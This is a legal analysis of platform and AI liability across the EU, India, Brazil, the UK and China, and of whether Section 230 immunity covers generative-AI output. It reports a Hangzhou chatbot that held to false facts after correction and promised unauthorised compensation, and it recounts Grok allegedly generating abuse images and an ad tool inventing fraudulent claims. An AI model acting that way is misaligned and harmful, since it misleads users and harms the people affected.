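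A more serious weakness is that companies assess their own risks. X left Grok out of its reports. Meta identified the danger of scam advertisements, but that danger remained largely unchanged over four annual reports, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Auditors do sometimes fail their own clients. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, after the site again refused to introduce site-wide age checks. But the audit didn't change Pornhub's policy, so audits still need a regulator to enforce their findings. The companies' reports do give the regulator evidence, since a company that has described a risk in writing can't easily claim that nobody foresaw it.

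Enforcement has been slow. The European Commission opened its case against AliExpress on 14 March 2024 and imposed the fine 28 months later. It began investigating TikTok in February 2024 and has not made a final decision on the app's addictive design. *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment*, written before the first fine, attributes the delays to the law's complexity and to tensions with the United States. Virkkunen (2025), in *Parliamentary question*, replied for the Commission that it had taken "swift and decisive action". That description fits one case, in which TikTok agreed in 2024 to withdraw a scheme that paid users of its Lite app for watching videos, less than four months after the Commission opened proceedings. Contested cases take longer, partly because companies are entitled to see the evidence and answer it, but the main TikTok investigation has already lasted more than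 two years, a large part of a young user's adolescence.

The duties could also suppress lawful speech, which includes sad videos and most bad medical advice. A platform that fears a fine of 6% of its turnover may demote anything on a sensitive subject, as the app in the example did by accident with the charity's videos. To guard against this, the DSA requires companies to protect free expression, among other rights, when they assess and reduce risks. The Commission's demands of TikTok so far concern viewing time, repetition and user controls, which a platform can change without banning any opinion. The objection is stronger for risks to "civic discourse", where a regulator's idea of harm may depend on its politics.

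### Overlap with the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also imposes systemic-risk duties, but they apply to models rather than to services, as the DSA's do. Sadeddine and colleagues explain that the Act presumes a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and that its developer has extra duties of risk analysis, testing, cybersecurity and transparency. If a model behind ChatGPT exceeds that threshold, these duties apply even when it answers without searching the web.

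When a company builds such a model into a designated platform or search engine, the AI Act's preamble presumes that a proper DSA assessment also satisfies the corresponding AI Act duties, unless the model poses significant risks that the DSA doesn't cover. Help with making a biological weapon might be one such risk. An AI Act ban on "nudification" tools, which took effect in the first week of December 2026, now addresses Grok's images more directly. Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed another prohibition before it had enforced the duties X already had.

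## Safe harbours in India, Brazil, the UK and China

In the EU, a precise complaint from any user can end a host's exemption from liability, but under Section 230 no complaint can. India gives the power to end the exemption almost entirely to courts and officials. Brazil's Supreme Court extended that power to users in 2025, and ruled that a host can lose its exemption without a complaint if somebody has paid to promote the unlawful content. The UK and China also have rules about complaints, but both rely more on regulators.

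### India: only a court or the government can give notice

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act frees an intermediary from liability for third-party information if it meets certain conditions. The intermediary must follow the government's due-diligence rules, must not have aided or induced the unlawful act, and must promptly remove unlawful material once it has "actual knowledge" of the material or the government notifies it.

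In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court read "actual knowledge" to mean knowledge of a court order. The court reasoned that companies such as Google and Facebook receive millions of requests and could hardly decide which were legitimate. It also held that a court or government may demand removal only on grounds for which India's constitution allows limits on speech, such as public order or defamation. The forum in version A of the painkiller case could therefore ignore a member's warning about the dose and keep its immunity.

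This protects services from private pressure but not from officials. X challenged Sahyog, a portal that many government agencies use to send removal notices. It argued that the portal bypassed the safeguards that Section 69A of the same Act sets for blocking content. The Karnataka High Court rejected the challenge in September 2025, and X said it would appeal.

Since February 2026, platforms have had three hours to comply with the notices instead of 36, according to Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content* (2026). The time starts when a court or competent authority flags the content, according to BestMediaInfo's *Govt notifies AI content rules* (2026). The new deadlines came in amendments about AI, but LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) explains that they apply to all content. For intimate images, a complaint from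 the person shown is enough, and the platform has two hours.

Three hours is rarely long enough for a lawyer to check whether an order is valid. A platform that misses the deadline risks losing its safe harbour. Outlook Business' *Meity Notifies IT Rules to Curb Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* explains that a platform keeps this protection if it removes a lawful post in line with the rules. Most companies will therefore remove posts before checking whether the orders are valid, which is the result that the judges in *Shreya Singhal* had tried to prevent.

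### India's rules on synthetic content

The same amendments created a category called "synthetically generated information". According to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*, such material must carry a label and data about its origin, and intermediaries have new duties to detect unlawful examples. Before publication, large social media companies must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use software to check the answers. Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* notes that the final version exempts routine and good-faith uses and gave companies only ten days to prepare before it took effect on 20 February.

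The definition covers sound, pictures and video that could pass for real people or events, but not text. A fake video of a doctor recommending the dangerous dose would need a label, but the chatbot's written advice in version D would not.

Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content, takedown timelines reduced* (2026) explains that "information" used for unlawful acts now includes synthetic material, so an intermediary's removal duties extend to it. Section 79 still covers only third-party information, so the change does not give AI developers immunity. To claim the safe harbour, a chatbot company would have to argue that its model's answer came from a third party.

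Section 79 has an unusual condition that could affect recommender systems. A service must either merely provide access to a communication system or not start the transmission, "select the receiver", or select or change the information. Read literally, the second option would exclude the network in version B, because it chose the woman as the receiver. The Delhi High Court was more generous to automated systems in 2016, when it held that MySpace did not lose protection merely because its software reformatted uploads and added advertisements.

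Section 79 gives advertising less protection. In *Google v. DRS Logistics* (2023), the same court held that Google takes an active part in its advertising business, including by selecting who sees the ads. Google therefore cannot use Section 79 for ads that infringe trade marks. The 2026 rules also treat a large platform as having failed in its due diligence if it knowingly promotes synthetic material that breaks the rules.

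### Brazil: from court orders to complaints

Brazil has drawn the clearest line between hosting content and being paid to promote it. Article 19 of its 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil da Internet, made a platform liable for a user's content only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. Two people won damages from platforms that had not disobeyed such an order, and the platforms appealed. One claimant had no Facebook account, but somebody created a profile in her name and used it to insult others. Facebook left the profile up after receiving a report. The other claimant was a teacher whom members of a group on Orkut, a Google social network, had called "ugly" and "unbearable".

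On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court (STF) ruled by eight votes to three that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. The court's summary, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*, sets out replacement rules that apply until Congress passes a new law. After hearing 13 requests for clarification, the court revised the rules on 17 June 2026 and declared the decision final.

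| Unlawful content | When the platform is liable |
|---|---|
| Libel, insults and other wrongs against a person's honour | It disobeys a court order |
| Most other crimes and unlawful acts | It fails to remove the content after a complaint, unless a careful review leaves reasonable doubt that the content is unlawful |
| Paid advertisements, paid boosts and artificially spread content | The law presumes fault without any complaint; the platform must prove that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time |
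| A closed list of grave crimes, including terrorism, child abuse and encouraging suicide | It lacks adequate systems for preventing or removing such content; one missed post is not enough |

The teacher would therefore still need a court order today. The judges kept the old rule for wrongs against honour so that people could not use complaints to suppress criticism. But once a court has ruled that a post is unlawful, all social networks must remove identical copies after a simple notice.

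The revised rules also make a platform that ignores a valid complaint jointly liable with the author, so the victim can collect the full amount from either. Baker McKenzie's *Brazil STF clarifies liability framework for application providers* advises platforms to keep records of their reviews, since they may need to prove their doubts were reasonable. The court set no general deadline for removal and did not require that content be manifestly unlawful, so companies have to guess how later judges will apply these rules.

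### Who paid for the reach?

According to the court's summary, the presumption applies to advertisements because the platform approves them before they run. Suppose a seller pays a social network to promote an illegal offer of prescription-only painkillers, and a buyer is injured. The buyer does not have to show that anyone reported the advertisement. If the seller posts the same offer for free and the recommender system makes it popular, the network normally becomes liable only after a complaint.

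The 2025 version used the phrase "presumption of liability", which could be read as making platforms pay damages even when they had not been careless. The revised text, which Justice Dias Toffoli drafted, refers to a rebuttable presumption of *fault* (Toffoli's *Proposta consolidada*). The injured person must still prove the harm and its cause, but the platform must prove that it was careful. *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*, an entry in Stanford University's WILMap database on intermediary liability, confirms that the decision does not impose strict liability.

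A government decree issued four weeks before the revision, Diário Oficial da União's *Decreto nº 12.975, de 20 de maio de 2026* (2026), still presumes "responsibility" for unlawful advertisements and boosts, and it took effect in July with that wording. The court's version should prevail, because the judges recognised the government's power to regulate only within the terms of their decision.

Payment is a practical place to draw the line because it leaves a record, which the decree requires platforms to keep for a year after an advertisement ends, and gives the platform a chance to check the content first. But it doesn't track harm very closely. A recommender system can show a free post to a million people, while a boost costing a few dollars might reach a thousand. The platform also earns advertising money from the attention the free post attracts.

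The presumption probably does not cover an ordinary recommender feed, although a claimant might argue that a recommender system is itself an artificial way of spreading content. The 2025 text referred to "artificial distribution networks (chatbots or bots)", and the 2026 text to "artificial mechanisms" of "inorganic dissemination". According to Baker McKenzie, the judges changed the wording to avoid suggesting that automation is unlawful in itself. The presumption is therefore aimed at tricks such as networks of fake accounts.

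Recommendation still matters elsewhere in the ruling. The court kept the old protection, which depends on a court order, for private messages and other services that do not interfere with the flow of information. A small forum that lists posts by date might try to claim that protection, though its moderation could count against it. The network in version B could hardly claim it.

A second decree, Diário Oficial da União's *Decreto nº 12.976, de 20 de maio de 2026* (2026), requires platforms to reduce the visibility of coordinated attacks on women without waiting for a complaint. It also prohibits online services from using AI to generate or alter intimate content of another person, and requires AI services to block requests for it. Platforms must remove such content within two hours of a victim's complaint.

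Brazil has no comparably specific rule for ordinary chatbot answers. TozziniFreire's *Novos decretos sobre responsabilidade de provedores de serviços de internet* (2026) lists generative AI among the services the decrees cover. But the first decree's main duties concern services that carry third-party content, and the advice in version D came from the developer's own model. The woman might have a stronger claim under Brazil's consumer code, which makes suppliers liable for defective services even without proof of fault.

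Brazil's data protection agency enforces both decrees. Companies had 60 days from 18 June 2026, until mid-August, to set up the systems that the court requires for grave crimes.

### The UK: duties without a claim for damages

The UK kept the EU's hosting exemption after Brexit, so a British host is generally not liable in damages for unlawful material it doesn't know about. The Online Safety Act 2023 adds duties of care, which the regulator Ofcom enforces. Search services and services that let users share content must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and protect children from some lawful but harmful material. In *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for members of Parliament, Woodhouse (2026) expects the Act to be fully in operation by mid-2027.

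Like the DSA's systemic-risk duties, these duties apply before anyone complains, but they also cover many smaller services. They do little for the woman in version B. She is an adult and the post about the dose is probably lawful, so the Act mostly leaves the network free to recommend it. A company's breach of the Act also does not by itself entitle an injured person to damages, so she would have to sue in negligence or on some other ground.

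The Act requires services to consider their algorithms, and how easily, quickly and widely content can spread, when they assess risk. Ofcom's child-safety codes recommend that risky services keep content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. The proposals behind Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2025), a statement on strengthening the codes, included keeping suspect posts out of recommendations until a moderator has checked them. The posts would stay up in the meantime, so a mistake would harm the author less than a wrongful deletion would.

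### Which chatbots the Act covers

A chatbot comes under the Act if it lets users share content with one another, searches the internet or publishes pornography, according to RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026). The Act therefore covers the search company's AI summary in version C. It usually doesn't cover a chatbot that answers one person privately from its training alone, although that chatbot's advice may be just as dangerous.

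Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* questions whether the safety duties apply to the output of a chatbot that the provider controls, even when the chatbot is part of a regulated service. Many speech crimes also depend on the speaker's intent. Under the Act, the relevant state of mind for automated content is that of whoever is assumed to control the tool, but a developer whose model encourages a user's suicide will rarely have intended it.

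When Ofcom investigated X over sexualised images made with Grok, the limited scope of the rules prevented it from examining the standalone Grok service in the same way, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers the power to extend the rules to illegal AI-generated content. In December the government opened a seven-week consultation on how to use this power, and it plans to put regulations before Parliament in 2027. The proposals cover image and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf, so AI agents could come within the Act. Companies that broke the new duties could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

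The 2026 Act also creates criminal offences. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) lists offences involving AI generators of intimate images and of child sexual abuse material. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a broader offence of developing or supplying a chatbot that generates certain prohibited content. A developer would need to check the wording of the offences before relying on either summary.

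Closing the gap this way would still not cover version D, because a wrong dose is not illegal content. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* likewise criticises the new measures for leaving out material that is dangerous but lawful. It adds that the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, also passed in 2026, may reduce some of these risks for children. For an adult, negligence law remains the more likely remedy.

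### China: recommending is evidence of what a platform should have known

China's Civil Code has a notice rule much like Europe's. A platform that receives a valid complaint about a user's wrongful content must take the necessary measures or be jointly liable for any further harm. It is also jointly liable if it knew or *should have known* about the wrong and did nothing, even if nobody complained.

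Chinese courts consider whether a platform amplified content when deciding what it should have known. In cases about reputation, privacy and similar rights, the Supreme People's Court tells judges to consider whether the service recommended, ranked, selected or edited the content, by hand or automatically. A Beijing court applied similar reasoning to copyright in 2021. The streaming company iQiyi had sued ByteDance because users of ByteDance's news app, Toutiao, were uploading clips from the drama *Story of Yanxi Palace*. The court held that ByteDance owed a higher duty of care because it recommended videos and gained from doing so, and awarded iQiyi 2 million yuan.

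This is a middle position between the American and Brazilian rules. Recommending a post weakens the platform's claim that it knew nothing, but doesn't make the platform the post's author or create a presumption of fault. Software can recommend a video that nobody at the company has seen, so judges must decide what the company could reasonably have detected.

China's separate rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, impose duties that providers owe to the state. Providers must not design algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. They must let users turn off personalised recommendations, and must not label a user's interests with unlawful or harmful keywords. The network in version B could have breached such a rule if it had treated the woman's searches about hopelessness as an interest and recommended content to match. It could be fined at most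 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000), and officials could also order it to suspend updates.

These protections come with political control. The same rules require recommendation services to promote "mainstream values", and the rules on generative AI require respect for "core socialist values". A democracy could adopt the duty to offer an off switch without those provisions, but it should be careful about copying a general duty to suppress "harmful" information.

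### The chatbot that promised compensation

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, make companies that offer such services to the public responsible as "producers" of online content. A company therefore cannot defend itself to the regulator by saying it merely carried what its model wrote. If it discovers illegal output, it must stop generating it, remove it, improve the model and report the matter. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label synthetic material. Abbas and colleagues note that the labelling rules are wider than India's because they cover text as well as images, sound and video, and that the penalties come from other laws.

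The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that being a producer does not make the company liable for every mistake, in a case that became known in January 2026. A man surnamed Liang had asked a chatbot about a university, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he corrected it, the chatbot insisted that it was right, offered him 100,000 yuan if it turned out to be wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

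The judges first held that the chatbot's supposed promise was not binding, because an AI system has no legal personality and so cannot make an offer itself, and the company had not authorised it to make one. They then classified the chatbot as a service, not a product, so the Civil Code's ordinary rule applied and Liang had to show that the company had been careless.

The judges reasoned that a general chatbot has no single defined use against which to test its quality, that its answers are not usually dangerous in themselves, and that its developer cannot foresee or control each one. They also feared that strict liability would hold back innovation. Under the ruling, a provider must strictly prevent output that the law prohibits, but for ordinary errors it need only take reasonable steps to improve accuracy and warn users clearly that answers may be wrong. The company had done both. Liang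 had also failed to prove that the false answer caused him any loss. Neither side appealed.

The ruling's reasoning applies better to a wrong campus address than to a wrong dose. If the woman in version D sued in China, she could argue that medical advice is dangerous in a way the judges did not have in mind, and that a general warning at the bottom of the screen was not enough. But if the court followed the Hangzhou court's reasoning, she would still have to prove fault, and the developer would point to its safety measures. Other Chinese courts are free to disagree, since a first-instance judgment does not bind them.

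### The four regimes compared

| Country | Basic rule | Trigger | Amplification | Generated output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Conditional immunity for third-party information | Usually a court order or government notice, with three hours to comply | No clear rule for feeds; Google lost protection for infringing ads | Labels for realistic sound and images; no clear immunity for a model's own words |
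| Brazil | Fault-based liability for third-party content | A complaint, or a court order for wrongs against honour | Presumed fault for paid or artificial promotion; ordinary feeds not named | AI intimate images banned; general law for most other output |
| UK | Hosting exemption, plus duties enforced by Ofcom | Knowledge ends the exemption; the duties apply without a complaint | Part of the required risk assessment; special limits for children's feeds | Covered if the chatbot searches, allows sharing or publishes pornography; extension planned |
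| China | Joint liability for users' wrongs, plus duties to the state | A complaint, or facts the platform should have noticed | Evidence of what the platform should have known | Provider has a producer's duties; Hangzhou required proof of fault |

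## Does intermediary immunity cover what a model generates?

Section 230 does not protect a service that is responsible, even "in part", for the "creation or development" of the information at issue. In version D of the painkiller case, the woman typed a question and the developer's model wrote the dosing advice. To get immunity, the developer would have to persuade a judge that the advice came from somebody else.

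No American court appears to have decided whether a chatbot developer can claim intermediary immunity for what its model generates. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026) still called the status of AI products that transform or summarise content "an issue of first impression", meaning one without precedent. The closest rulings concern Meta's tools for rewriting advertisements.

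### How a model writes an answer

A search engine finds a stored page and displays all or part of it. A language model, by contrast, is trained by software that repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside it so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, stresses that people choose this goal and the training data. Developers then refine the model using human judgements of its answers, and a deployer may add its own instructions.

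When the woman asks about her medicine, the model calculates a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose that after "you can safely take up to", the word "eight" has a probability of 95% and "thirty" has 1%. The software usually picks with some randomness, so most people who ask would get the right number and a few would get a dangerous one. Nobody at the company knows in advance which words a particular user will see.

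Someone injured by the words on a stored page can sue the author. A chatbot's sentence usually has no such author, because the model generates it from patterns in millions of documents. But models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, and a chatbot that searches the web may quote the pages it finds. A single answer can therefore contain both copied sentences and new ones.

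### Six outputs, ordered by what the service adds

The table lists outputs by how much the service contributes to them, from least to most. The last two columns show where each side of the debate would end immunity. On the narrow view, a service loses immunity as soon as its model produces new wording. On the broad view, it stays immune as long as other people supplied the substance, either in a prompt or in the data the model used.

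| Output | Example | What the service adds | Narrow view | Broad view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted snippet | A search page shows a stranger's sentence about the dose | Selection and trimming | Immune | Immune |
| Summary | The model rewords that sentence | New wording | Not immune | Immune if accurate |
| Blend of sources | The model joins one page's dose to another page's reassurance | New wording and a new combination | Not immune | Immune if each part has a source |
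| Rewritten advertisement | A seller's "strong pain relief" becomes "safe at any dose" | Possibly a new claim | Not immune | Immune if the tool treats all advertisers alike |
| Free answer | The chatbot recommends a dose from its training alone | All the wording and the choice of what to assert | Not immune | Arguably immune, as derived from the prompt and training data |
| Invented fact | The chatbot cites a medical trial that never took place | The fact itself | Not immune | Very hard to defend |

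Some uses of AI fall below the first row because the public never sees the model's output. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal judge in California held that a platform doesn't lose its immunity by using AI to moderate posts, according to Crowell & Moring.

The material contribution test from *Roommates.com* suggests a position between the two views. The judges wrote that a website can correct the spelling of a user's message and stay immune, but if it deletes the word "not" from "he did not steal the artwork", it has created the libel. The same test can apply to the AI summary in version C. If the web page gave the dangerous dose and the model repeated it accurately, whoever wrote the page supplied the harmful part. If the page warned that the dose was *not* safe and the model dropped the warning, the search company supplied it.

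This approach fits the statute better than either of the others. Rewording a sentence is a kind of creation, but it doesn't cause the harm if the original was equally dangerous. In practice, though, a judge would have to compare the output with the prompt and the sources, which usually means examining evidence, so the company would lose much of the benefit of early dismissal.

### The case against immunity

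The strongest argument against protecting chatbots rests on the words "in part". A user who asks a leading question may be partly responsible for the answer, but the developer is still partly responsible too, because it chose the training data, methods and safeguards, and its software generated the answer.

Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, agree with this reading. Cox, a former Republican congressman, said in 2023 that when ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense" (quoted by Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*). Wyden, a Democratic senator, told Reuters (as reported by Gizmodo) that the law covers hosting and organising users' speech and does not shield a company from the results of what it does or makes itself. Their agreement shows that the narrow view isn't partisan, but their statements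 have little legal force. Congress voted on the text in 1996, and judges give little weight to what legislators say about a statute decades later.

Opponents of immunity also cite Justice Neil Gorsuch's remarks in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*. He said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which he described as content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and "is not protected". He then said, "Let's assume that's right," according to Washington Examiner's *AI chatbots aren’t protected by Section 230, Gorsuch says*. He was setting up a question about YouTube's recommendations, so the remark was a premise, not a ruling, but it suggests that at least one justice found the narrow view natural.

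In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley argued that generative AI should not be categorically immune, and that immunity in a given case depends closely on how the system works. They also warned judges to consider which designs their rulings would reward. For example, if quotation is immune and paraphrase is not, a developer has a reason to make its chatbot quote more. That might help users check an answer, but the chatbot could also end up repeating dangerous pages word for word when a careful paraphrase would have corrected them.

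Section 230 defines an "information content provider" as a "person or entity". Software is legally neither, so a developer could not successfully argue that the chatbot is the other provider. Accepting that argument would also leave victims worse off than people injured by a forum post, who can still sue whoever wrote it when Section 230 protects the forum. The law professor Eugene Volokh, whom Brown quotes, objects that immunity for libellous AI output would "completely cut off any recourse" for the victim.

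### The case for protecting some output

Supporters of immunity also have a textual argument. Section 230's definition of an interactive computer service includes providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or reorganise or translate it. Gorsuch was paraphrasing this list. A summary is a digest, so Congress apparently expected protected services to produce something like it. But the definition only determines which companies can claim immunity, not whether what their software writes counts as somebody else's information. The argument therefore helps an accurate summary or translation far more than a free-form answer.

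Courts have also applied immunity to text that software assembled. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Colin O'Kroley sued after he searched for himself on Google and found his name beside "indecency with a child," a charge he had never faced. The underlying web page listed his unrelated lawsuit directly after a child-indecency case, and Google's automated excerpt ran the two entries together. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Google was immune because its automated trimming and formatting did not amount to creating or developing the content.

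*O'Kroley* helps AI developers because Google's excerpt misled readers where the full page probably would not have, and a blend of sources can mislead in the same way. But every word in the excerpt came from the page, which is not true of a model's paraphrase. A New Jersey federal judge took a similar view of autocomplete in *Obado v. Magedson* (2014), reasoning that suggested search terms show only what other people have connected with a name. A chatbot that completes a sentence about a medicine does more than report what people search for, because readers take the sentence as an answer.

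The broadest argument for immunity is that a generative model is a neutral tool. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, point out that its output depends on what the user types and that it works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. They rely on *Goddard v. Google* (2009), in which a judge held Google immune even though its keyword tool had suggested terms to advertisers allegedly running scams. Those advertisers decided whether to use each suggestion, just as a scammer decides whether to run an advertisement that a model has drafted.

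This argument is persuasive when the user supplies the harmful part. If a man tells a chatbot to write that his neighbour is a thief, and then posts the result, the accusation is his and the model has only phrased it. The woman in version D, by contrast, asked an honest question. A tool that treats all its users alike can still give one of them a dangerous answer.

A related claim is that chatbots merely "remix" what other people wrote. One of the lawyers suing Google for the activist Robby Starbuck argues in Daily Journal that this claim should fail whenever the false information did not exist in any form before the chatbot published it. He has an interest in the outcome, but his point is sound, because a developer cannot attribute an invented medical trial to a third party if no third party ever mentioned it.

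In 2023 the lawyer Jess Miers, a prominent supporter of immunity, argued on the website Techdirt that Section 230 covers generative AI, according to Above the Law's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*. Miers, now a law professor, has since changed her position. She told Brown that chatbots express their developers' "own editorial framing", which makes the developers at least partial creators whom the statute does not protect. She still thinks liability is hard to justify when a company has taken reasonable precautions and a user deliberately gets around them, and she expects that generative AI will eventually need its own immunity. A new statute would address her concern better than stretching the 1996 wording, because it could make those precautions a condition of protection.

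### Forrest and Bouck: who wrote the scam?

Andrew Forrest, an Australian billionaire, discovered in 2019 that advertisements on Facebook were using his name and image to sell fraudulent investments. He complained to the company several times and sued in 2021. A California state judge dismissed the case, largely because of Section 230. Forrest then amended his complaint, and Meta moved the case to federal court.

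In June 2024, in *Forrest v. Meta*, Judge P. Casey Pitts allowed claims for negligence and misuse of Forrest's likeness to go ahead. Forrest alleged that Meta's software mixed and matched images, video and text in advertisements, and used generative AI to produce the versions people were most likely to click on. Pitts held that this raised a factual dispute over whether the tools were neutral or had contributed to what made the advertisements unlawful.

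Goldman argues in *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads* that the case should have ended like *Goddard*. He complains that Forrest never clearly explained what the tools had added, and that the judge made Meta disprove a vague allegation. He also notes that courts have used the phrase "neutral tools" since *Roommates.com* without defining it.

*Bouck v. Meta*, decided on 24 March 2026, went further. Scammers had advertised investment groups on Facebook and Instagram, then used WhatsApp to persuade people to buy China Liberal Education shares, which became nearly worthless. At least 86 versions of the advertisements featured Savita Subramanian, a well-known analyst at Bank of America. The investors blamed three of Meta's tools. The first chose an advertisement's layout and placement, and the second recombined the advertiser's own material. The third, Advantage+ Creative,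 could generate new text and images.

Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, relying on a Reuters journalist's experiment with Meta's Advantage+ Creative. The journalist had asked the tool for an advertisement about "making 10% weekly returns". It repeated that offer and added new language, including a promise of steady weekly income from "our proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool needed "inspiration from the scammers" but wrote that the new language "is still the creation of Meta" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026)).

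The experiment showed what the tool could do, but it didn't establish whether the tool had done the same for these scammers. Seeborg had to assume that the investors' allegations were true, and a trial might have shown that the scammers wrote every false statement themselves. His reasoning is still the closest a court has come to deciding whether the immunity covers generated text. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) suggests that under the ruling, anything new a model writes falls outside the immunity, while verbatim copying stays within it. That is the narrow view in the table. The ruling can also be read less broadly, because the new lines in the Reuters test contained fraudulent promises of their own. Those promises would count as a material contribution even if harmless rewording did not.

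On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a parallel case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs blamed Meta for algorithmically amplifying scam advertisements. He followed *Dyroff* in treating amplification as protected. Under the two rulings, Meta would be immune in Seeborg's court if its software had promoted the painkiller seller's false claim, but probably not if the software had written it.

Baran and colleagues worry about what happens once immunity is gone. A company that merely assisted a fraud is ordinarily liable only if it knew about the fraud, whereas the creator of a false advertisement can sometimes be liable without that knowledge. In their view, Seeborg could have kept Meta in the case as a contributor without calling it a creator. Section 230 makes no such distinction, since a company responsible "in part" loses the immunity either way, but the label could affect whether the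 plaintiffs must then prove that Meta knew about the fraud.

Seeborg was in any case willing to infer knowledge. Meta argued that automated systems had reviewed the advertisements, and he answered that Meta could not claim ignorance just because it had given the job to software. Goldman objects that Seeborg passed over the difficult question of when a machine "knows" something. An AI company will face the same question whenever a user's prompt reveals a plan to do harm and no employee reads it.

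Seeborg still dismissed *Bouck* on 11 June 2026, under a federal statute that bars many state-law class actions over false statements that lead people to buy securities. To get past Section 230, the investors had argued that Meta itself made false statements, and that argument brought their case within the securities statute. Another judge dismissed two similar suits in July for the same reason. The statute would not bar a claim by the woman in version D, because she bought no shares.

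*Forrest* continues, and Meta's position has weakened. On 10 August 2026 Pitts found that the company had been grossly negligent in failing to preserve data about how its tools altered the advertisements. Where the delivery records are incomplete, the parties must now assume that every alteration the software prepared appeared in an advertisement. Forrest still has to show that the alterations contributed to the fraud. An AI developer that wants to blame the user for a harmful output will likewise need records of what the user typed and what the model added.

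### Why chatbot developers seldom rely on Section 230

In the first lawsuits over chatbots, the parties have mostly argued about issues other than intermediary immunity. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) describes a group of early cases that depended on product liability, negligence and defamation law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a boy's suicide, the chatbot company relied on free speech. When Google asked a Delaware court to dismiss the defamation suit *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, it disputed publication, fault and damages. The July opinion in that case by Adams (2026) does not mention Section 230.

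OpenAI has raised this defence at least once, citing Section 230 in its November 2025 answer to a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT (1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, a repost of an NBC News report). Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in a later suit over a shooting at Florida State University, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

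The omission of Section 230 from motions to dismiss suggests that experienced defence lawyers consider the argument weak. Google has used Section 230 successfully for years and would be unlikely to leave it out if it expected to win on it. But a company may instead prefer to win on narrower grounds than risk the first appellate ruling that chatbots have no immunity. It may also find it awkward to argue that a chatbot's output is both its own protected speech and somebody else's information. A defendant can also list Section 230 in its answer to the complaint and argue the point later, once it has evidence about the user's prompts. Leaving it out of an early motion therefore doesn't establish that the defence is weak, and judges will not decide whether it applies until a defendant raises it.

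Lawsuits over Grok's sexualised images may force a decision. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued its developer, xAI, in March 2026, alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. Miller (2026) writes in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors* that the case could test the boundaries of Section 230. Both sides can make their best arguments, because a user supplied the photograph and the request, while the model generated the nudity. The teenagers should win this point under the material contribution test, because what Grok allegedly added is what makes the images unlawful. A ruling may take some time. In the summer, the parties to a proposed class action over similar images were still disputing where the case should be heard and whether the plaintiffs could remain anonymous, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

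### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

Congress could remove the uncertainty with one sentence. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, tried to do so on 14 June 2023, when they introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), from Hawley's Senate office, presents the bill as a clarification that the immunity does not apply to claims based on generative AI.

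The bill's wording went further than that, because it would have lifted immunity whenever the conduct behind a claim involved a service's "use or provision" of generative AI. According to R Street's *S. 1993 Coalition Letter* (2023), a service that offered AI tools, or moderated posts with them, could have become liable for content its users wrote. The free-speech group TechFreedom added that the definition of generative AI would cover predictive text and search suggestions. On that reading, the forum in version A could have lost its protection by using a language model to look for dangerous medical advice, which is the kind of moderation Congress passed Section 230 to encourage.

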